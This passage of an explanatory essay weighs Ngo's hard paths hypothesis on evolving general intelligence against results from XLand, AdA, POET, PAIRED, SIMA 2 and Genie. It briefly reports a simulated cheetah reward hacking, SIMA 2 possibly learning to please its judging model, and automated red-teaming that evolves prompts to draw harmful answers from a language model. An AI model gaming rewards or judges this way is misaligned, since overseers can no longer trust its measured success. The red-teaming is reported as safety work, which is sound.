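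Shulman and Bostrom think octopus or crow intelligence could also be a dead end, like a chess program that beats people at chess but can't be improved into a general reasoner. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) warns against treating other minds, such as those of octopuses and their relatives, as lesser versions of our own. The common ancestor of these animals and humans may also have had a lucky feature on which all later intelligence depended. Nervous systems evolved before these lineages split, so the animals can't be used to judge how hard it was to evolve neurons.

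None of these animals has reached human level. Shulman's slides on the subject list the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may be a hard step beyond what crows and octopuses can do, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain. The last step could be easy even though only one species has taken it, because the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans may have done this by occupying the niche of dominant tool-user and driving many other species extinct.

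### What the timing of evolution suggests

Evolution's timetable can also show roughly how many hard steps there were, though not how hard they were. A step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period during which a planet can support life. The economist Robin Hanson compares hard steps to locks that someone has one hour to pick by trial and error. Among the people who succeed, a lock that usually takes a hundred hours will have taken about as long as one that usually takes a million years.

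The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets where intelligence appears within the habitable period $T$, the share where it has appeared by time $t$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The Earth may have about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, which would mean intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period ($t/T = 0.8$). If intelligence required seven hard steps, 21% of the planets that produce it would do so as early as Earth did, but if it required twenty, only about 1% would. Human intelligence is therefore unlikely to have required dozens of very improbable steps.

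Hard steps also tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. This is encouraging for AI if the hard steps were inventions such as cells, which engineers can do without. But a single hard step between apes and humans would make the hard paths hypothesis true of the part of evolution that matters most for general intelligence.

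### Giving animals human-sized brains

Ngo's thought experiment concerns that last step. Suppose each member of some species had as many neurons as a human, but its brain stayed the same size and weight and used no energy. Bodies couldn't change, but the structure and contents of brains could evolve for about a hundred million years without any human contact. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should develop it under these conditions.

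Ngo expects that almost all animal species, if given plentiful neurons, would evolve new mental skills suited to their way of life, but that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Solitary animals would gain little from communicating. Language may not be worth much even to social animals, since no species besides humans has even a rudimentary version of it. Most animals can't handle complex tools. A species might also become so good at exploiting other animals that further intelligence would bring no benefit. If Ngo is right, plentiful neurons aren't enough for general intelligence, and a very large neural network could remain a specialist for similar reasons.

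The outcome is Ngo's guess, and the rule that bodies stay fixed makes failure more likely, because in nature a species with spare brainpower might evolve better hands. But the rule suits the comparison with AI, since a simulated agent usually has to use the body its designers gave it.

Ngo cautions that even if many species succeeded, they might have done so because of something they share with humans but not with machines. Sexual selection, for example, is ancient and may have been essential. DNA can also store only a limited amount of information, which might act as a form of regularisation and push animals away from narrow solutions. Success by chimpanzees would be especially weak evidence because they are so similar to us. Success by many species would therefore be weaker evidence of easy paths to general intelligence, but the caveat doesn't help explain away a result in which most species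 failed.

One reader of Ngo's post took it to argue that elephants didn't become intelligent, despite their huge brains, long lives, social groups and ability to handle objects. Ngo replied that he was instead claiming that elephants *wouldn't* become intelligent. The fact that they haven't tells us little, because if they had, they would be the ones asking why primates hadn't.

### Replies from Gwern and Byrnes

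Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that a shortage of good environments wasn't holding researchers back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a Go simulator. Agents struggled with some Atari games, and adding hundreds more would not have helped. OpenAI's Universe project offered a huge number of tasks and failed anyway. Collecting the text wasn't the difficult part of making GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and its training didn't use all of that text even once.

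Ngo conceded that environments were probably not the bottleneck in 2020, but said he was mainly thinking about the coming decades. He asked what researchers would do with algorithms ten years more advanced and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they wouldn't know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, environments would eventually become the bottleneck. Gwern's examples show what limited scores on existing tasks, but an agent might have achieved perfect scores on all those tasks without general intelligence.

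Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that human evolution had to solve chicken-and-egg problems. Speaking is useless without listeners who understand, and the abilities needed to run a technological society bring little advantage before such a society exists. Byrnes suspected this was why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. AI starts in a world that already contains language, and GPT-3 had learned many human-like concepts from text. He thought the design of its network was holding it back, and that a better-designed network trained on the same text might become an AGI.

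Ngo accepted the point about language and edited his post. He was less convinced about architecture. He agreed that future designs would be more powerful, but thought that what they learned would still come mostly from their environment. He argued that if GPT-3 predicted text well without reasoning, predicting text might not require reasoning, just as playing chess does not require general intelligence. But he agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so GPT-3's poor reasoning is no longer good evidence against learning from text.

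### Genomes and weights

Evolution can't set the connections in a human brain one by one, because the genome is too small to list them. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that it holds at most about a gigabyte. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits. A full list would therefore need

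$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

Specifying every connection in the human brain would take roughly a million times more information than the genome can hold. Evolution therefore has to rely on short rules for wiring a brain, and each animal learns the rest. Zador suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" favours general-purpose wiring that can be reused for many tasks. Lungfish have genomes over 40 times larger than ours, so our small genome may be an advantage rather than an unavoidable limit.

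Ordinary AI training adjusts every weight directly, so it can incorporate information much faster than evolution does. That speed is a reason for optimism about machines. But training can also store many narrow tricks that would never fit in a genome, so there is also reason to expect hard paths.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a bottleneck helps. The researchers trained a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a larger one. When the genome was 322 times smaller than the network it generated, that network could recognise 94% of handwritten digits before any further training. However, these starting weights slightly slowed the larger network down when it learned to recognise clothing.

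The bottleneck was more useful for a simulated cheetah that earned reward for moving forward quickly. Without it, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or glide on its back, which is reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend). With the bottleneck, it ran normally, and it adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found much more compressed networks that performed as well as ordinary ones.

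These results give some support to Ngo's suggestion that limited DNA storage matters, but running under stronger gravity is only a variation of the same task. If the bottleneck turned out to be essential for general intelligence, developers could build one, as these researchers did.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human history is a poor guide to AI for a different reason. People who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI abilities, often point to how quickly humans outstripped what evolution had built into them. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns this way is lost when it dies, but human culture began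 to save some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

AI developers don't delete a network's learning after each small improvement to the training method, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope also argues that people became so versatile because each generation gave the next a wider range of things to learn, not because of a small change to the brain. If so, open-ended culture mattered more as training data than as selection pressure. Machines might then become general by learning from broad enough material, without having to survive in an open-ended world.

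Pope's account leaves out some important evidence. Chimpanzees pass on tool use, so not everything other animals learn dies with them. Herrmann's comparison of apes with toddlers also suggests that human brains differ from ape brains in some important way. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that even a full explanation of one episode in human history wouldn't make evolution irrelevant to every question about AI.

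### Designers and inherited data

Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Designers can concentrate on reasoning and provide tests that get gradually harder, so that small improvements are always rewarded. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment built to produce intelligence would probably work better than a copy of nature.

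To repeat evolution's search, designers would have to greatly reduce the computation it requires. Simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed about $10^{16}$. Avoiding evolution's waste might reduce the computation by a factor of $10^5$ or $10^{25}$, and Shulman and Bostrom see no good way to tell which.

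The freedom to design an environment is less useful if nobody knows what to put in it. For example, Ngo says that if general intelligence developed because flexible hands made tools worthwhile, designers would need a world where an agent can handle objects in almost any way. The best video games of 2020 were far from offering this. He also warns against being sure which tasks require general intelligence, because earlier researchers were sure and turned out to be wrong.

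Machines can also learn from what intelligent people have already written. Our ancestors had to develop language, mathematics and science, while a language model can read about them. Of the differences between evolution and training, this one gives the strongest reason to expect an easier path to intelligence for machines. It also makes human evolution less relevant, because a system that learns from the results of human intelligence may not need the conditions that produced it. The advantage may be smaller for abilities with few written examples. Ngo suggests that an AI might need to see thousands or even millions of scientific theories before it learned to invent new ones instead of repeating those it had read.

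## Simulated 3D worlds and what agents learn in them

In 2020 Ngo thought that even the best video games fell far short of the rich worlds in which a general intelligence might have to train. The following year, DeepMind researchers introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world that can host an enormous range of games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes how they built it and what agents learned there. The team wanted an agent that could do well at games it had never played, rather than another specialist in one game.

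### How an XLand task is built

Each task combines a world, a game and co-players. The world is the physical layout at the start of play, with a walled floor plan, ramps to higher levels, and movable objects in four shapes and three colours. Up to three players take part, and each carries a gadget. A freezing gadget holds an object still for five seconds, while a tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds and returns it to its starting place. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera.

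The game gives each player a goal made up of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". The only relations are being near, being on, seeing and holding, along with their negations. Each goal offers one or more options, and an option is a set of predicates that must all be true at once. For example, a player might have to either hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or stand near the yellow sphere while looking at an opponent.

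At every time step, a player earns 1 if at least one of its options is completely true and 0 otherwise. Let $\phi_{ij}(s)$ be 1 if predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$ of the world, and 0 if it is false. The reward is then

$$r(s)=\max_i\ \min_j\ \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is the value of the best option. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so an agent can earn at most 900. To score well, an agent has to make its goal true quickly and then keep it true.

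The agent receives its goal in coded form, but it can't see the other players' goals or its own reward. It has to work out from the camera images whether it has succeeded.

Very different games fit this format. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, a player earns reward for holding a sphere of one colour only if the opponent isn't holding the colour that beats it.

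Co-players range from one that never moves to well-trained agents, and they can change the best behaviour. Suppose a player can earn reward by holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If a rival runs off with the purple one, the player should go for the yellow one. If the rival instead attacks with a tagging gadget, the player may do better to hide first, or to tag the rival before being tagged.

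Stooke and colleagues estimate that a floor plan of nine by nine tiles can take more than $10^{16}$ forms, and that the predicates allow more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. Many of these games differ only in the colours of the objects, so the real variety is smaller. The smoothness of the task space probably matters more than its size. A small change to a world or goal usually changes the challenge only slightly, so a designer or a program can lead an agent from an easy task to a hard one in small steps.

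### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn much from. The team therefore used an automatic curriculum, a procedure that picks training tasks according to what the agent can currently do. For every proposed task, the program runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task only if the results pass three tests:

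- The agent has not already solved the task. With the example thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give, it must not score more than 450 in any of its ten episodes.
- The agent does better than the control policy. In the example, it must beat random play by more than 2 in all ten episodes.
- The control policy does poorly. In the example, its average return must be below 5.

In a hypothetical task, the agent has to bring a purple sphere down a ramp and put it near a black cube. The invented scores below show how this task would do on the tests as the agent improves, and how an altered version would do.

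| Situation | Agent's returns | Random returns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0 to 40 | 0 to 7, average 1 | Reject: the agent sometimes does no better than random play |
| Later | 15 to 320 | 0 to 7, average 1 | Accept |
| Later still | 380 to 610 | 0 to 7, average 1 | Reject: the agent has largely solved it |
| The sphere often rolls down to the cube by itself | 250 to 440 | 0 to 200, average 60 | Reject: luck is enough to score well |

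The filter keeps the agent training on tasks where it has made some progress but still has much to learn. No rule makes the tasks harder in any particular way, but during training opponents became stronger, games became more competitive and goals offered fewer options, because the agent had stopped learning from easier tasks.

The filter can't help the agent learn a task until the agent has some success on it. An ability that brings no reward in its early stages therefore has to develop through other tasks. This is the difficulty behind Ngo's hard paths hypothesis.

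### Populations and generations

Thresholds that suit a beginner may hold back a stronger agent, so the team let the thresholds change too. They trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds and learning rate, and compared them from time to time. If one agent was at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's settings. This method, called population-based training, resembles natural selection, except that each copy also inherits everything the stronger agent has learned.

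The team repeated this process for five generations. Agents in each new generation imitated the best agent of the previous generation early in training, a technique known as distillation. That earlier agent also joined the pool of co-players, so later generations faced stronger opponents.

For the first two generations, the team changed the reward to encourage exploration. An agent earned reward for making its goal true, and then for making it false again. If it had just brought a sphere to a cube, it would next earn reward for separating them. Under the ordinary reward, an agent might already be earning reward without knowing it, and could lose that reward by moving things around. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

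Stooke and colleagues measured progress on a separate set of test tasks. They divided the agent's score on each task by an estimate of what the best available agents could achieve, then ranked the results from worst to best, because an average could hide complete failure on some tasks. A 10th percentile score of 82% means the agent reached at least 82% of the estimated best score on nine-tenths of the tasks.

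| Result on test tasks | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with some reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| 50th percentile score | 79% | 112% |

Scores can exceed 100% because the reference level comes from other trained agents, which don't play perfectly. The team examined the tasks on which the final agent earned no reward and concluded that people couldn't have solved them either. Some required the agent to make an opponent hold an object, and in one, a physics bug had put an object out of reach. The agent therefore earned some reward on every test task that was possible, although one rewarding step out of 900 is enough to count.

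To see which methods mattered, the team trained more agents with parts of the procedure removed. Without the task filter, the 10th percentile score fell by about 65%. Removing population-based training lowered it by about 20%, and also replacing the specially designed network with a simpler one lowered it by roughly another 30%. The filter and the exploration reward mattered even more early in training. Agents that started from scratch with both earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents without them learned nothing useful.

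A vast world was therefore not enough by itself. These results fit the hard paths hypothesis, at least for the training methods of 2021, because an agent given random tasks made much less progress. But they also show that designers don't have to plan the path themselves, since a fairly simple program can find suitable next steps if the world contains them.

### How far the skills carried over

The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the training program would normally generate. The final agent's average return on these tasks was 585. Returns cannot exceed 900, so this was at least 65% of the best possible result.

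In capture the flag, the best agents of the fourth and fifth generations both found the opponent's cube, but the fourth-generation agent often got lost on the way back. Another task rewarded agents for keeping a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward only while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and often used its own body to trap it against a wall.

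Skills learned in one game sometimes helped in another. As training went on, agents got better at both hiding and seeking, even though full hide and seek was not among the training games. Some of those games did reward a player for seeing another player. Agents also cooperated more often with copies of themselves as training went on, in a game where each player could cooperate or try to dominate, but they tended to dominate much less experienced agents. This fits Ngo's remark that interactions between agents can produce cooperation as well as competition.

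In one test, the goal was on a higher floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another test, it rearranged three cubes for nearly a minute before finding the right order. Stooke and colleagues describe this as experimentation but acknowledge that throwing things around may simply be a habit the agent falls back on when nothing else works. Such a habit can be useful in many tasks without any understanding of tools.

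The agent could also change its approach partway through a task. In one episode it set out to take a black pyramid to an orange floor, then saw a yellow sphere and took the pyramid there instead, because that also met its goal. This is a simple example of flexibility, one of Ngo's six traits of agency. But the designers had built the network to estimate the value of each option separately, so the agent didn't have to come up with the idea of comparing options itself.

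The agent failed other tasks that required skills it had not learned. Training worlds never contained a pit without an exit, so when an object lay across a chasm, the agent fell in and stayed there. It could not build several ramps in a row to climb several floors. It also failed to lead a pursuing opponent onto a particular floor, because it never experimented with how the opponent would respond.

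Extra practice fixed some of these problems. The team fine-tuned the agent (trained it further) on individual hand-written tasks for about 30 minutes each, and its average score rose from 39% of the maximum to 77%. Agents trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks. After fine-tuning, the agent could lead its follower to the right floor in an easy version of that task. General training had helped the agent learn faster, even where it didn't produce zero-shot generalisation (success on an unseen task without further training).

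### Other ways of generating tasks

XLand's filter selects from tasks that a separate program has already generated. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had earlier tried to evolve tasks and solutions together in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, taking nature as their model. For example, evolution produced both tall trees, whose leaves are hard for animals to reach, and giraffes, which are one solution to that problem.

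POET's environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses for a two-legged walker. The program makes new courses by adding gaps, stumps or rougher ground to old ones, and keeps those that an agent seems likely to master with more practice. Each course has its own agent, but the program regularly tests agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent if another does better.

These transfers were essential, because agents could not learn the hardest courses from scratch or by practising on a series of courses that led directly towards them. They sometimes first needed a skill that had developed on a different course. Wang and colleagues think the path to human-level AI may be similarly unpredictable, so automating the search for useful challenges might work better than having people choose them all.

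They also argue that competition at a fixed task such as Go will never produce general intelligence, so the environment must keep changing, and eventually the reward must change too. By that standard, POET was only a first step, since its agents only walk. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledged that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduces PAIRED, a method that is meant to adjust difficulty without hand-set thresholds. It trains a program to design environments, such as mazes, that maximise the agent's regret. A program that places blocks at random rarely produces a maze worth solving, and one that is rewarded whenever the agent fails learns to wall off the exit.

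Regret is the difference between the best return possible in an environment and the return the agent actually gets. Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and compares it with the protagonist, the agent that the designers want to improve. In an environment with settings $\theta$, their returns are $U^\theta(\pi^A)$ and $U^\theta(\pi^P)$, and the estimated regret is

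$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi^P,\pi^A)=U^\theta(\pi^A)-U^\theta(\pi^P)$$

The regret is 0 if the exit is unreachable and both agents score 0, or if the room is empty and both score 0.9. A maze where the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.3 gives a regret of 0.5, so the program is rewarded most for mazes that are difficult but possible. Once the protagonist has learned to solve them, the program has to find harder ones.

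Dennis and colleagues found that PAIRED produced increasingly complex mazes. Its agents did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained with random or purely hostile designs. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that minimises its worst-case regret will succeed wherever success is possible. In practice, the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's ability. If neither agent can solve a maze, it appears useless for training, even when a better agent could learn a great deal from it.

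A simpler successor called prioritised level replay samples tasks at random instead of designing them, estimates the agent's regret on them, and keeps an archive of those with the highest estimates for further practice. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a version for two-player games that chooses the environment and the opponent together. An agent may do well in a particular laser-tag arena against most opponents but badly against one, and choosing the arena and opponent separately could miss that combination.

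### An agent that learns by experimenting

The first XLand agents mostly had to succeed at a new task straight away. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a DeepMind agent called AdA to improve through trial and error. They added production rules to XLand. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The agent may be shown the whole rule, only part of it, or only that a rule exists.

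AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory of what happened. The network's weights stay the same throughout, so any improvement comes from remembering recent attempts, which is called in-context adaptation. AdA can also observe its reward and how many trials remain.

In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but there is no black cube at the start. One pair of objects will produce it. Another pair will vanish, taking with it something AdA needs. A simplified version shows why memory is so valuable here. Suppose there are two possible pairs, each equally likely to be the right one, AdA can try only one per trial, and the right pair is worth 100 points. Without memory, AdA would guess correctly half the time and average 300 points over six trials. With memory, it would lose at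 most the first trial, so its average would be

$$\tfrac12\times 600+\tfrac12\times 500=550$$

Training adjusts AdA's behavior in earlier trials based partly on rewards from later ones. An unsuccessful first trial can therefore be worthwhile if it gives AdA information it can use later, like the time spent weaving a basket in the berry-picking example. Many tasks also include rules that lead to dead ends, so combining objects carelessly can put the goal out of reach.

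On hidden-rule tasks, AdA typically tried different combinations, found one that worked and then repeated it more efficiently. It improved with extra trials on more than 80% of the test tasks. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained with only one trial per task, so learning to experiment hadn't made it worse at succeeding immediately.

The team then compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and rules. Both the people and AdA scored higher when they had more trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the people did, especially over the first few trials. People could do some tasks that AdA couldn't, such as using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in AdA's training. AdA did better on others, probably because they demanded precise control.

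AdA matched people's speed at adapting to a new task in a familiar kind of world, but the comparison doesn't show that it learned as efficiently as people overall. It had already trained for 100 billion steps, which is over 400 years of play at its rate of 7.5 steps per second. People also came to the test with long experience, but most of it was of a different world. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

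AdA could also learn from an expert to some extent. In one experiment, an agent that had already practised the task controlled AdA's body during the first trial, while AdA received the usual observations. AdA did better in later trials than without this help, although its training had never included demonstrations. Some human demonstrations also worked well, but AdA couldn't learn skills from them that were too different from those in its training. This is a very limited form of the social learning that may have been important in human evolution.

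### Task variety, network size and memory

Bauer and colleagues tested whether AdA would benefit from a wider range of tasks. They compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks, made by combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, with training on a pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Networks of the same size did better on new tasks after training on the larger pool, most clearly on the tasks where the agents were weakest. A bigger network also gained more from the larger pool than a smaller one did.

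Part of this may come from environment scaling, or training on more environments with different rules. But the larger pool contained more floor plans and goals as well as more production rules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. In another comparison, agents trained in simpler worlds gained less from larger networks. This supports the idea that an environment can become a bottleneck, as Ngo expected for more advanced systems.

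The team also varied the size of the network's main part, a transformer, from 6 million to 265 million parameters (weights). Larger networks did better, especially when they had more trials to adapt. But without first imitating a smaller agent, a network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. When computing power was limited, the largest network was not always the best choice.

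AdA's scores also kept rising as the team extended the agent's memory from about 600 time steps to 4,200, even on tasks that would have fitted into a shorter memory. Networks that could retrieve information from particular past moments adapted far better than a standard recurrent network, which has to compress everything it remembers into a running summary.

The choice of tasks mattered again. AdA learned much more with an improved version of the XLand filter than with random tasks, and it did best with prioritised level replay. It seems to have needed broad experience, a capable network and a good curriculum, so its success can't be credited to its environment alone.

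### What these agents did not show

The agents became general only within XLand. The tests changed the layouts, goals, rules and opponents, but every task used the same physics engine, the same controls and the same small vocabulary for describing goals. A person who has learned to carry blocks up a ramp can also learn to read a map or settle an argument, but nobody tested these agents on anything so different.

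Most of the tasks also gave little reward for long-term strategy. An episode in the original XLand lasted two minutes, and nothing an agent acquired carried over to the next. AdA's usual training episodes lasted at most four minutes. When trained with at most six trials per task, AdA stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the team trained it with up to 24 trials and gave it a longer memory, it could adapt for more than half an hour. Training therefore rewarded AdA for using information over longer periods, but only within the limits the designers had set.

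The designers also supplied every goal. An XLand agent given a new goal partway through an episode did almost as well as if it had started with that goal. This flexibility is useful, but it means the agents provide little evidence about what goals an AI might develop for itself. Training also gave them no reason to protect their goals, because nothing they did could affect which goal they received.

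Even the supply of new challenges may have been limited. Hughes and colleagues considered the agent AdA open-ended for only about a month. It was still improving after five weeks of training, including the training of the smaller agent it imitated. But its task generator could only recombine a fixed set of shapes, colours and relations, whereas human culture keeps adding new kinds of things to learn.

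### What has replaced XLand and AdA

By 2026, XLand and AdA are no longer state-of-the-art. AdA's largest version had 533 million parameters, and Bauer and colleagues believed it was the largest model yet trained from scratch with RL. Researchers now often build agents for 3D worlds from a model already trained on text and images, and they train or test these agents in commercial games or in worlds generated by another neural network. Much of the RL for the leading AI systems uses tasks that involve text, code and software tools.

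Researchers have also applied automatic task generation to language models. Samvelyan's thesis begins with agents in a dungeon game and ends with a program that evolves diverse prompts to make a language model produce harmful answers. Researchers have used the program's results to make Meta's Llama 3 models safer. AdA had to learn from scratch how to see and move, while a pretrained model starts its first task with a great deal of knowledge. That knowledge makes the model more useful but also makes Ngo's argument harder to test, because any general ability the model shows may have come from human writing instead of the simulated world.

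## Commercial games, generated worlds and transfer

The XLand agents could handle new games as long as those games used XLand's physics, controls and objects. If they had learned more general skills, they should also have been able to handle worlds that other people built for other purposes. Commercial video games are a convenient test because each has its own rules, menus and look.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which follows short instructions in everyday language in several commercial games. A version trained on every game but one did nearly as well in the missing game as an agent trained only on that game. This was real transfer, but of fairly simple skills, such as turning left and climbing a ladder, that work in much the same way in most 3D games.

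### How SIMA 2 plays

Its successor, SIMA 2, came out in November 2025 and is built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. DeepMind's SIMA Team explains in *SIMA 2* (2025) that the agent receives an instruction and the screen images a human player would see, but none of the game's internal data. It outputs text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning before acting. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and walked there.

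The team built SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, by training it to imitate people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. For some recordings, one person watched and gave instructions while another played, so that the instructions came before the actions. A larger Gemini model added examples of reasoning and dialogue. SIMA 2 then practised with RL on tasks whose success a program could check. People had suggested most of these tasks after exploring a random point in a game. So people supplied most of the skills and goals before the agent learned anything by itself.

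The team also trained SIMA 2 to stand still after finishing a task, and in some tests it failed if it kept acting. This rewards an agent for pursuing a small goal and then stopping, which is very different from the kind of ambition that worries Ngo.

### Success in familiar and unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The people were very experienced at these games, but some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people did better without the limits. SIMA 2 still struggled with combat, such as hunting a deer, which requires creeping up from downwind and reacting within a split second if the deer bolts.

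For a harder test, the team kept two games out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, and MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. In MineDojo, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories the team used, while SIMA 1 completed only two types of task, digging up dirt and fighting a spider.

The team also recruited people who played video games but had never played either of these two games. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of MineDojo tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time, but warned against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agents tended to explore badly.

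The comparison also leaves out how people improve after their first attempt. The team counted only first attempts because a human player learns the mechanics and layout within two or three tasks and is then no longer a beginner. SIMA 2 has to respond quickly, which limits it to a short memory, so it can't build up much knowledge of a game as it plays. AdA, the XLand agent that learned by trial and error, was better equipped to learn during play, but only within XLand.

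ASKA and Minecraft also resemble the training games, since players in all of them gather materials, craft tools and build. The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans a planet with a suction device, resembles them less. The researchers guided SIMA 2 through the game's first 15 to 20 minutes, one instruction at a time. When the words ABSORB and HOLD appeared on the screen, the agent worked out that it had to hold down the mouse button, which an agent that couldn't read would have had to discover by accident.

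Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 1 had practised in many games but lacked Gemini's knowledge and reasoning, and it transferred poorly. SIMA 2's success in new games seems to depend on both gameplay training and Gemini's abilities, though the two SIMA agents also differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't a clean experiment.

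SIMA 2 was also tested on tasks outside games. After all its training, it scored about 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions, relative to the original scores. The SIMA Team regards these losses as modest, but the lack of any gain matters more for the idea that rich 3D worlds produce general intelligence. It is weak evidence against the idea, because training a model on one kind of data often erodes its other abilities, and the team was trying to preserve Gemini's reasoning, not improve it. Still, the results don't support the hope that acting in a 3D world makes a system better at everything else.

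### Practice without human players

In the next experiments, SIMA 2 learned from its own play. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable in the current game situation. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts. The model proposing tasks could use the scores to assign more practice on weak skills, so the tasks formed an automatic curriculum.

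The team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for hours. But the same Gemini model supplied the rewards and scored the results, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what that model scores highly.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Gemini chose the tasks, and the agent practised until it had mastered ASKA's crafting menu, which it had failed to use at first. It could then progress far enough to build a shelter within an hour, much further than the original SIMA 2 got. Building a shelter depends on the game's rules, so pleasing a judge wouldn't have been enough. The researchers still told the agent what to do at each stage.

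Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) presents this cycle as a path to agents that learn with minimal human intervention. The paper also reports that the agent has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether the goal has been met.

### Worlds generated frame by frame

A conventional simulator records where every object is, and its code determines what happens when objects meet. Somebody has to write that code, which limits how varied the world can be. A learned world generator replaces the code with a neural network trained on video. The generator starts from a text description or a picture, then predicts each new frame from the recent frames and the player's key presses. The network contains a world model, which is knowledge that lets a system predict what will follow from an action.

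DeepMind's Genie 2 generated interactive 3D worlds in 2024, usually for 10 to 20 seconds at a time and for at most a minute. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) quotes DeepMind as saying that a shortage of rich and diverse environments had traditionally held back the training of more general agents for such worlds. Ngo predicted in 2020 that environments would become a bottleneck. Genie 3, which DeepMind previewed in August 2025, is a more ambitious attempt to remove that bottleneck. According to Google's *AI world model now available for Ultra users in U.S*, it simulates physics and generates the path ahead in real time as the user moves.

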